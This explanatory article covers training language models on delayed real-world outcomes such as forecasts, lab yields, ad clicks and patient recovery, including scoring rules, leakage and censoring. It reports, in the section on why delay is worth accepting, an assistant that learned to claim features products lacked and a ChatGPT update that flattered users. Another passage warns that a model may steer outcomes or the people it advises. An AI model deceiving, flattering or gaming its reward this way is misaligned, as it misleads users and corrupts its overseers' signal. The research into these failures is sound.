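# Delayed real-world outcomes as a training signal for language models

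## What does it mean to train a language model on delayed outcomes?

A language model is a program that generates text one piece (a token) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it to answer questions or carry out tasks. Much of this later adjustment uses rewards. The model writes something, a person or a program scores it, usually almost immediately, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

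Training a language model on delayed outcomes means rewarding or labeling its outputs using facts about the world that become known days to years later. Such a fact might be the result of a football match or a patient's discharge from hospital. An outcome's resolution is the moment when it becomes known and can be matched to the earlier output.

### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the terms using a thermostat. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose on or off at a given temperature. The policy is close to random at first, and over many trials the choices that lead to reward become more frequent.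 For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible reply to a prompt some probability. Training shifts those probabilities by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

A reward of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what other replies to the same prompt would have earned. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, therefore samples several replies to each prompt, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the reply's advantage. Training raises the probability of the tokens in replies with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If every reply earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no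 training signal. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time.

Current practice relies mainly on two sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. Collecting the comparisons takes a while, but afterwards the reward model can score a new reply immediately. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the reply. If the task is to add up all primes below 20, the reward is 1 when the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write computer code, the program runs tests on it. Both methods assign the reward before anyone has acted on the reply. This doesn't matter for a sum, which is right or wrong whatever happens next, but it matters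 for a forecast or a piece of advice, because the reward can't take into account what happened afterwards.

### Four families of outcome

The simplest kind of delayed outcome is the answer to a question about a future event. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe from a company that offers model training as a service, uses questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. One question is whether Real Madrid will beat Paris Saint-Germain. The background material given to the model stops at noon on 8 July 2025. The market closed about 33 hours later and resolved to "no", and its record supplies the outcome for training. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) builds its training data from news about politics, economics and business, with delays of days to several weeks. A separate language model with access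 to later news determines whether each event happened and codes it 1 or 0. It is not shown the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise without favouring any particular answer.

The second family is experimental results from laboratories. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a system in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein from cell extract instead of living cells. The automated laboratory of the company Ginkgo Bioworks mixed the ingredients, incubated them for a planned 20 hours, and measured the yield in grams per litre from the protein's fluorescence. A single reaction took about a day, but six rounds of experiments, covering 29,527 recipes, took six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where one can often evaluate an idea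 without a physical experiment. Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 the yields to read before the next round but describe no change to its weights, so their system produced delayed outcomes without training the model on them.

The outcome can also be a business metric. Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text, and in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the model behind it using click-through rates (clicks divided by views). A click comes within moments of a view, but most views bring none, so comparing two similar texts reliably takes many views and, usually, days or weeks. Advertisers had often run one ad with several texts, so the developers trained a reward model on pairs of these texts, counting the one with the higher click-through rate as better. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers,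 those given the new model had a click-through rate 6.7 per cent higher than those given a model trained only to imitate curated ads. Advertisers ultimately want purchases, but Jiang and colleagues decided against using them because they were too rare and too noisy a measure.

The fourth family of outcomes is patient recovery. Treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, requires repeated decisions about fluids and about drugs that raise blood pressure. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) divides an intensive-care stay into four-hour steps, with 25 possible treatments at each. The hospital's records contain the outcome, which becomes known only when the stay ends, often days after a decision. Training a language model directly on that outcome would require dividing credit for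 it among all the decisions in the stay and the tokens that expressed them. Pei and colleagues judged this too unreliable. Instead, their language model learns to imitate clinicians and proposes treatments, and a separate numerical model, fitted to the outcomes, chooses among them.

### Scoring a forecast

Yields and clicks are already quantities, and more is better. A forecast is a probability, but the event either happens or does not, so the developer needs a rule that turns the forecast and the outcome into a reward. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, which is ln *p* if the event occurred and ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. Higher is better, and the best possible value is zero.

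Suppose a model samples four forecasts of the probability that Real Madrid will win, and the team does not win. The last column shows the GRPO advantage when the reward is the log score. The group's average log score is −0.81.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.22 | +0.59 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.51 | +0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.92 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | −1.61 | −0.79 |

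Turtel and colleagues train this way, with four forecasts per question and the log score as the reward. Thinking Machines samples 32 forecasts per question and uses one minus the Brier score as the reward. The choice of score matters most for confident errors. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.999 and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is just below its worst possible value of 1, while the log score is −6.9. The log score would fall without limit as the forecast approached certainty, so Turtel and colleagues keep all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999.

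Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70 per cent chance and reports 0.7, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it exaggerates to 0.9, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Honest reporting is guaranteed to give the best expected score only if the report does not affect the event.

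Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70 per cent, about 70 per cent happen. Turtel and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and comparing the probabilities in each bin with how often the events occurred. A good forecaster also has to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who answers every question with the overall frequency of "yes" can be nearly calibrated without doing so. On Thinking Machines' validation questions, that strategy earned a reward of 0.771, only slightly more than the 0.750 for always answering 0.5, while the recipe's default model reached 0.829 after training.

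### Predicting an outcome or helping to cause it

An ad text, a protein recipe and a treatment all help cause the results the developer uses to judge them, while the football forecast has no effect on the match. How much a model can learn from a single outcome depends on whether its output only predicts that outcome or helps cause it.

Once the match is over, its result can be used to score every probability anyone might have given, including all four in the table, so comparing a group of forecasts needs no further trials. When the model chooses actions instead, each alternative has to be tried separately. Facebook can show two ad texts to different people, and a laboratory can fill another well, but a patient receives one treatment at each step, and the records contain no outcome for the others. Pei and colleagues cite these missing outcomes, along with the delay, as a reason for not training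 their language model on outcomes directly.

### Outcomes in an archive and outcomes still to come

Developers can sometimes avoid waiting for outcomes by training on questions that have already resolved. Turtel and colleagues did this with 5,120 questions dated between July 2024 and January 2025. The model receives only news published before each question's date, and its reward can be calculated immediately because the outcome is already known. Training this way is fast, but the model must not see any information from after the question's date.

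*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training system that waits for real outcomes. At 20:00 each day, the system issues questions that should resolve the next day. The model searches the web and gives a probability for each question, and the system stores a full record of the model's steps. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up the answers, fills in the missing rewards and updates the model. The answers can't leak to the model because they don't exist yet when it makes its predictions. However, feedback takes a day, and the system drops any question whose source has not published a usable result.

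Archives of past actions, such as ads and hospital records, show only the outcomes of choices that people made. If doctors seldom gave a treatment, the records contain little evidence about whether it works, even if it looks promising. Archives of events don't have this limit. The protein laboratory didn't have it either, because it could test whatever GPT-5 proposed, but it had to run the experiments and wait for the results.

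### Why accept the delay?

People who judge an output before its consequences are known can be wrong. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this on natural language processing research ideas, some written by human experts and some by a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers who read only the ideas rated the AI's higher overall, at 5.38 against 4.60 out of 10. Then 43 researchers were each randomly assigned one idea and spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out. Reviewers who saw the finished projects rated the AI's ideas lower, at 3.41 against 3.97. With so few projects, the difference between these later scores could be chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores was statistically significant. For most measures, the early scores were only weakly related to the later ones. The later scores are still human opinions, though they come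 from reviewers who had seen experimental results.

A judge can also be fooled, and training makes this more likely because it reinforces whatever earns a good rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, the other from ratings given after a simulation of what the customer bought and whether it met their needs. Then 200 people shopped with one or the other. Their ratings straight after the conversation were similar, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first assistant and 3.69 for the second. Once buyers learned whether the product had the feature they required, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Of the buyers who used the first assistant, 64 per cent chose to return the product, compared with 23 per cent for the second. The first assistant had learned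 to claim features that products did not have. The experiment is evidence for collecting ratings later, but because language models simulated both the raters and the consequences during training, it does not show how well real outcomes would work as the reward.

Something similar happened in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days, because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

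A grounded reward is measured from the consequences of an output, rather than from a judgment made before those consequences are known. Silver and Sutton introduce the term in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where they propose that AI learn mainly from such rewards. Grounded rewards protect against a judge's errors only to the extent that they measure the consequence that matters. If the goal is purchases, for example, clicks are an imperfect measure because people can click without buying.

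Training on delayed outcomes faces serious obstacles. Delay slows every round of learning, and the model may have changed by the time the result of its earlier output is known. Outcomes are also scarce. The 43 research projects took more than 4,000 hours of expert work, whereas a program can check thousands of sums in a moment. Outcomes are noisy because luck can make a sound forecast fail or a poor one succeed. They can also be confounded when another factor, such as how ill a patient already was, affects both whether anyone uses the AI's output and how things turn out. Finally, a model that can influence the outcome may be rewarded for making a forecast come true or steering the people it advises, rather than for forecasting accurately or advising well.

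## Can past events supply the labels without waiting?

Retrospective labelling, or training on questions that have already resolved, avoids the wait for outcomes as long as the model has no information from after each question's date. Such information can reach the model through its memory, the pages it reads, their order in search results, or the wording of the question.

### How an old event becomes a reward

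Turtel and colleagues made each of their 5,120 training questions, and the reward for answering it, in four steps:

1. They froze an archive of English-language news at a past date, relying on the publishers' timestamps and leaving out articles with missing or ambiguous ones.
2. An automated pipeline wrote a yes-or-no question about an event that should resolve after that date, using only the frozen archive.
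3. A resolver, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for the answer in later news. Its weights stayed fixed throughout, and the developers discarded any event it could not resolve with high confidence.
4. The model in training read material from before the date and gave four probabilities, and GRPO adjusted its weights using their log scores.

The answer to every question was known before training began, so the training was entirely offline. Turtel and colleagues did not test whether the model could keep learning from new events once it was in use.

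The model was Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. Its training questions ended on 30 January 2025, and all the test questions came from 1 February 2025 or later. On a test of 500 questions from the same pipeline, its Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198. A second test used 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

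| Model, on 293 Metaculus questions | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.2472 | −0.7210 | 0.2175 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.2390 | −0.7000 | 0.2289 |
| Qwen3-235B, without forecasting training | 0.2111 | −0.6828 | 0.1905 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.1793 | −0.5738 | 0.1042 |

Answering 0.5 every time gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693, so the untrained model's forecasts were of little use. Better calibration accounts for some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. About 30 per cent of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve to "yes", according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). If the same held for these 293 questions, a forecaster who always answered 0.3 would get a Brier score of 0.21, about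 the same as the much larger Qwen3-235B. The trained model's score of 0.179 suggests that it also became better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

### Finding enough questions

Few of the resolved questions on prediction platforms suit this kind of training. In Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic counted about 848,000 numerical questions that resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026. Removing duplicates left 304,000. Dropping questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices left 6,600, and dropping low-quality questions, such as what someone will say or what a price will be the next day, left 3,900.

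Mantic therefore built a pool of 45,000 questions that language models wrote from the news. One is how many vessels will remain in the Persian Gulf, according to the latest count Japan's Foreign Ministry has reported by 30 June 2026. As training raised the model's scores on held-out questions of this kind, its scores on public questions from the three platforms rose too.

Mantic's model also does its own research, which requires point-in-time data, meaning news, economic statistics and encyclopedia pages as they stood when someone could have asked the question. The company keeps a copy of Wikipedia's complete revision history, 1.32 terabytes of indexed text, which lets the model search Wikipedia as it was on any past date. It stores the data partly for speed, because thousands of copies of the model do research at once during training, and the run would have taken about nine years at the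 rate limits of outside data services. In the summer of 2026, two AI systems, including Mantic's, outperformed all of the more than 600 human forecasters in the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting competition.

Yes-or-no questions also have a weakness as training material, because bad reasoning still has a good chance of producing the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, mainly used questions with short free-text answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Their training questions came from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote three questions per article, taking each answer word for word from the text. A second model rejected questions that the article did not clearly settle, picked the best one from each article, and rewrote wording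 that gave the answer away. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained.

Free-text answers need a different score, for which the model gives one answer and a probability *q* that it is right. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*². When trained on this score alone, the model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40 per cent of questions, because a correct guess at low confidence added little (0.19 at *q* = 0.1). Chandak and colleagues added a full point for any correct answer, and the share of "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent. The bonus does not depend on *q*, so the model still scores best by stating its true probability. On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the resulting model, with 8 billion weights, had a better Brier score than OpenAI's far larger GPT-OSS-120B.

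A single event can also supply several training tasks. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events at several dates before it resolved, with a new news search each time, producing 3,965 tasks. On later events, the Brier score was 0.731 before training, 0.668 after training with one date per event, and 0.626 after training with several. This version of the score adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. But they don't add independent evidence, because all the forecasts for one event share the same outcome.

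### Leakage through the model's memory

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data should end. If an event resolved before the cutoff, the result may be in that data, and training then rewards recall. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that published cutoffs are only approximate. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowledge of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a November visit in advance, but prompting with a later cutoff is still one way to look for knowledge that a model denies having. A model's release date is the firmest limit, because its weights normally don't change afterwards.

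By that standard, the separation in *Future-as-Label* is not certain. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events resolved after the model's cutoff. But Chandak and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3 models, found no official cutoff for the Qwen3 family, and Alibaba released the weights in April 2025, two months after the earliest test questions. Qwen3 models usually respond as if 2024 were in the future, which suggests that any leak was small. Mantic tested its model on 200 questions asked after 15 September 2026, the cutoff of the model it started from. The training question about vessels in the Persian Gulf resolved well before then, so the starting model may already have seen the answers to at least some of Mantic's training questions.

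Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff doesn't reveal whether it memorized the earlier outcomes. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four still did better on the older questions. The models could not have memorized those outcomes, but they knew more about the period close to the end of their training data, and that knowledge became less useful as time passed.

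Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to distinguish memorized outcomes from the effect of recency. If the cutoff is known, performance that doesn't rely on memorization should decline gradually across it, so a sudden drop at that date points to memorized outcomes. Another way is to compare how the model's scores change over time with those of a similar model whose cutoff is too early for it to have seen the outcomes. Applied to current models, these methods revealed one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff, but no significant leakage in five other models that the simple comparison would have flagged.

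Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort a forecast's score. Suppose a model would have forecast 0.4 without any such memory, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.7, the score improves to 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome multiplies its Brier score by (1 − *w*)², so moving it halfway cuts the score by three quarters. A model in training can therefore get most of the available reward from a partial memory of the outcome.

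Keeping only events from after the cutoff is safer but leaves much less to train on. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose also using invented events and older events that the model recalls poorly. Using older events requires a way to measure recall, and the GPT-4o example shows that a model's denial that it remembers an event is not enough.

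### Leakage through search

Many forecasting studies have relied on search-engine filters that restrict results to pages from before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, requesting pages from before each question opened. A language model then graded every page for later information. Its grades matched human ones on 76 per cent of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Google returned at least one page containing major later information for 71 per cent of questions, and at least one that gave the answer outright for 41 per cent. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 per cent.

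El Lahib and colleagues then had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions using pages from the Google search. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major later information or the answer. The clean pages gave no improvement over having no pages. A developer who trusted the date filter would have mistaken the difference between the two scores for forecasting skill.

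The leaks took several forms. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. The leak in a 2016 article was in the "related articles" beside the text, which included a report of a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so filtering by the page's own date would not have caught it. Missing information can also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, so the model could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

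Stored copies that nobody can later edit prevent most of this. Several research groups use CC-News, a public collection of news pages that keeps each article as the crawler found it. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, each with an exact creation time, and its database returns nothing written after the chosen date. News articles are harder to date. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dates them by the publisher's metadata and uses the time of capture only as a fallback. If a publisher revised an article before the crawler reached it without updating the metadata, its recorded date would be too early. Chandak and colleagues allow for such errors by using only articles from at least a month before a question resolves.

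Search ranking can leak information about later events even when every page is authentic. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, and pages about American politics ranked highly, although the date had no special connection with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. For comparison, a similar search for "June 18" returned mostly ordinary results about the date. A search engine that only counts words would avoid this bias but find fewer relevant pages. Another option is a ranking model trained before the events. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses one that finished training in mid-2025 to search for news about events in early 2026. Chandak and colleagues used a ranking model from the same family, but for training questions that ended in April 2025, so it may have favoured articles that only later proved important.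 Nobody has measured how much this affects training.

### Questions written with hindsight

The text of a question can reveal its answer. More than 40 per cent of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. They tested the effect by training the same model on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved its forecasting, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more.

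Other clues are harder to remove. Newspapers mostly report what happened, so a question based on an article tends to have the answer "yes". It may also be oddly specific. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from an earlier dataset about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so a model can guess the answer from the question itself. Using only questions that have already resolved can also give away answers, since some questions can resolve early in only one direction.

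To detect such clues, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions alone. On one set of four-option questions generated from news, its accuracy reached up to 80 per cent, compared with 25 per cent by chance. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for Metaculus, its accuracy was 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The model predated the events, so its success must have come from patterns in the questions. Turtel and colleagues avoid the problem by writing each question from earlier news only. Chandak and colleagues write theirs from the article that contains the answer, but the answer is a name or place, so a bias towards "yes" reveals much less.

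The official announcement of an outcome can also come after earlier reports have revealed it. *FutureSim* replays January to March 2026 one day at a time, while AI agents read each day's articles and revise their forecasts on 330 questions. While preparing the questions, Goel and colleagues had models with web access find the earliest date on which each answer could be inferred. One rejected question asked which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States in April 2026. The official notice naming Mexico appeared in January, but a model judged that earlier reports had made the answer clear by November 2025. A forecaster given the news up to December would therefore have already had the answer.

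Finally, one training example can reveal the answer to another. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for naming the winner of an election has learned something about who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model always knows the recent past and practises only short-range forecasts. Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between date order and random order. Worked examples can also reveal later events. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a teacher model could use the historical answer when preparing demonstrations, so the developers removed those that contained future information before training a student model on the rest.

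### Wrong answers and uneven coverage

Automatic resolvers make mistakes. Bosse and colleagues used three AI agents to look up the answers to 1,499 questions and a fourth to settle disagreements. An expert then checked 100 of the questions, chosen at random. The system had answered two of them incorrectly and two more that it should have cancelled because the required data was not available. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 per cent. The expert spent 13 minutes on each question, and at that rate it would take more than 1,000 hours to check a training set the size of Turtel and colleagues'.

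Random errors of this kind train a model to be underconfident. If a resolver reverses 2 per cent of its answers, events with a 99 per cent chance of happening are labelled "yes" about 97 per cent of the time, so a forecast of 97 per cent gets the best expected score. Under the log score, a few errors can also have a large effect, because a confident, correct forecast scores very badly if its label is wrong.

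The selection of questions also affects what a model learns, and its effects are harder to notice than those of wrong labels. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency and sport, while the site Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym. News coverage also has gaps, because journalists stop writing about a company when it closes. A dataset drawn from later news will therefore rarely include a question about the company's revenue for the following quarter, although that question would have been sensible a year earlier. Reuters and the Associated Press block the crawler behind CC-News, and Chandak and colleagues took their training articles from only five outlets.

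Developers also discard questions for which the archive holds too little evidence. For *Hindcast*, Ye and colleagues cut 3,427 resolved yes-or-no markets to 216, partly to balance topics and answers and partly to keep only markets that Reddit had covered well beforehand. They judged coverage by looking for posts that supported the eventual answer, which tends to exclude surprising outcomes. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models on these markets, but it made forecasts worse where Reddit contained only speculation. A model trained on well-documented events may therefore learn to rely too heavily on its sources on other subjects.

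### What an archive cannot contain

Better archives and resolvers can reduce all these errors, but no archive holds the outcomes of actions that nobody took. Goel and colleagues can replay three months of news because an agent's forecasts would hardly have changed those events. They exclude tasks in which the agent acts on the world, because they would then have to invent what happened next.

The limit already applies to some forecasts. Mantic used its trained model to make 100,000 forecasts of the 2027 revenue and earnings of S&P 500 companies, covering 50 economic and political scenarios. For each scenario, the model forecast each figure twice, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it does not. Company reports will eventually supply the real figures, but only one forecast in each pair can ever be scored. No archive will ever contain the difference between the two, which is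 what someone deciding how to act would want to know.

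## How can training go on while outcomes are pending?

If no archive holds the outcomes a developer wants, the model has to produce its outputs now and learn from the results later. FutureWorld, the live forecasting system, updates its model each evening on the previous evening's forecasts.

### A loop with a one-day delay

Han and colleagues take questions from 72 websites, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on 18 April. Each day, the system selects 500 questions on many subjects from about 2,000 candidates. The model makes four attempts at each question and must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The reward is the negative of the Brier score. Once the outcomes are known, the system replays the saved attempts and applies GRPO to the text the model wrote, leaving out the search results.

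Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with about 3, 4 and 8 billion weights, for eight days. They tested the original models and all the daily versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days, with gains in most subjects. The models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions. The experiment did not include a model trained for the same time on past events, so it doesn't show that live training works better. The models could also look up betting odds on prediction markets, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to find them.

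Over five days, Han and colleagues' system could not retrieve answers to an average of 35.65 per cent of questions, because some websites published late and some events did not take place as planned. They discard these questions after one failed attempt, so a batch of 500 would leave about 320 for training. A second attempt a day later would recover some of them. For their benchmark, they wait two days instead of one, which increases the share of questions with answers.

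### What a ninety-day delay would change

If each question took ninety days to resolve and the system waited for one batch of answers before issuing the next questions, it could complete about four updates a year instead of 365. At that rate, the eight rounds of training that Han and colleagues ran would take almost two years.

The developer could instead keep asking the model 500 questions a day. After the first ninety days, a batch would resolve every day, and daily updates could resume. About 45,000 questions would be pending at any time, with 180,000 stored attempts, a manageable amount of data. But the feedback would be ninety days old. If an update on day 100 made the model overconfident, the first rewards for its overconfident forecasts would arrive on day 190, after many more updates.

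### Training on an older model's outputs

GRPO works best on outputs the current model has just produced, but when outcomes are delayed, the rewards are for outputs from an earlier version of the model. Even in FutureWorld, each batch appears to be one update old when it is used, because the system issues new questions half an hour before it processes the previous day's answers. With a ninety-day delay and daily updates, each batch would be ninety updates old.

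The standard correction multiplies the reward for a stored output by the importance ratio, the output's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. If a reply had a probability of 0.2 under the old model and has 0.1 under the current one, the ratio is 0.5. Its reward counts half as much because the current model would produce that reply half as often.

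This correction becomes unreliable for long outputs, because the ratio for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1 per cent more likely, the ratio for the reply is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If it makes each token 1 per cent less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004. A few replies could then dominate an update. GRPO therefore usually applies the ratio to each token separately and limits its effect, often to a range of about 0.8 to 1.2. A token whose probability has already moved beyond the limit in the rewarded direction adds nothing further to the update. The limit keeps training stable, but the model can learn less from data as it gets older.

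A simpler solution works for forecasting, because an event's outcome can score any forecast of it. The developer can save the question with a dated copy of the evidence and ask the current model for new forecasts once the answer is known. This removes the need for importance ratios. But it turns live training into training on past events, and ninety days of updates on other questions may have revealed the answer to the model. It also doesn't work for ads or treatments, because those outcomes depend on the choice the older model made.

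### Changes in the world and its users

The world also changes while outcomes are pending, a problem known as nonstationarity. A sales message written in March responds to what customers wanted then, even if it isn't judged until June. Importance ratios don't correct for changes in the customers, because they only account for changes in the model.

Developers in online advertising have faced this problem for years. They train models to predict which clicks will lead to a purchase, but many purchases come long after the click. As Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) describe, commercial systems update their models frequently to follow users' changing needs, but the newest data has the least complete outcomes. Waiting makes the outcomes more accurate but the data less relevant.

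### Why early answers are a biased sample

Training on outcomes as soon as they arrive can also teach a model the wrong probabilities. Suppose a developer has 100 questions, each asking whether a different event will happen within a year. Thirty of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. A question resolves to "yes" as soon as its event happens, but to "no" only at the end of the year.

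| Months elapsed | Resolved "yes" | Resolved "no" | "Yes" share of resolved questions | "Yes" share if pending questions count as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 6 | 15 | 0 | 100% | 15% |
| 8 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 12 | 30 | 70 | 30% | 30% |

After six months, a model trained only on the resolved questions would learn to expect every event to happen. If it gave every event a probability of 1, its Brier score over all 100 questions would be 0.70, compared with 0.21 for always answering 0.3. Counting the pending questions as "no" is less harmful, but teaches the model to answer 0.15, half the true frequency. The pending outcomes are censored, meaning the developer knows only that the events have not happened so far.

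The bias can also favour "no". Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which could resolve to "no" at any time but not to "yes" before 2026. They also found censoring in published test sets. Halawi and colleagues (2024) had collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one about whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by then only if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in that dataset had resolved early, as had at least 10 per cent in a dataset from Tao and colleagues (2025).

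Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by now. This removes the bias, but in the example it means waiting the full year for all 100 questions. FutureWorld largely avoids the problem because its questions should all resolve the next day. Questions about who will win a football match or an election avoid it too, since the answer arrives at the same time whoever wins.

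Purchases often have no natural deadline. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) points out that a user who will buy later looks exactly like one who will never buy.

### Estimating the outcomes that have not arrived

A delayed-feedback model estimates both how likely an event is and how long it takes to show up. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, developed one for purchases that can come up to a month after an ad appears. Let *p* be the probability that a click ever leads to a purchase, and let *H*(*a*) be the share of eventual purchases that have happened by the time a click is *a* days old. The probability of having seen a purchase by then is *pH*(*a*). If there has been none, the probability that one is still to come is

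*p*(1 − *H*(*a*)) / (1 − *pH*(*a*)).

For a recent click, this probability is close to *p*, so the lack of a purchase means little. For an old click, it is close to zero, and the model can treat the click as a "no". Chapelle estimates *p* and the delays together and lets both depend on the features of the click. The model assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, so a purchase that is still to come has the same chance of arriving in the next day however long ago the click was.

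The same method also gives the right answer for the example of the 100 questions, where the delays are evenly spread instead of exponential. After six months, half of the eventual "yes" answers have arrived, so *H* = 0.5. The 15 "yes" answers so far come from 15 per cent of the 100 questions, so *p* = 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. Each of the 85 pending questions then has a 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6 per cent, chance of ending in "yes", which gives an expected 15 more "yes" answers and 30 in all.

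The result is only as accurate as the estimate of the delays. If the developer wrongly believed that three quarters of the "yes" answers arrive in the first six months, the estimate of *p* would be 0.2, and if the developer believed that only a quarter do, it would be 0.6. Early data can't easily reveal such an error, because common events that take a long time look much like rare events that happen quickly.

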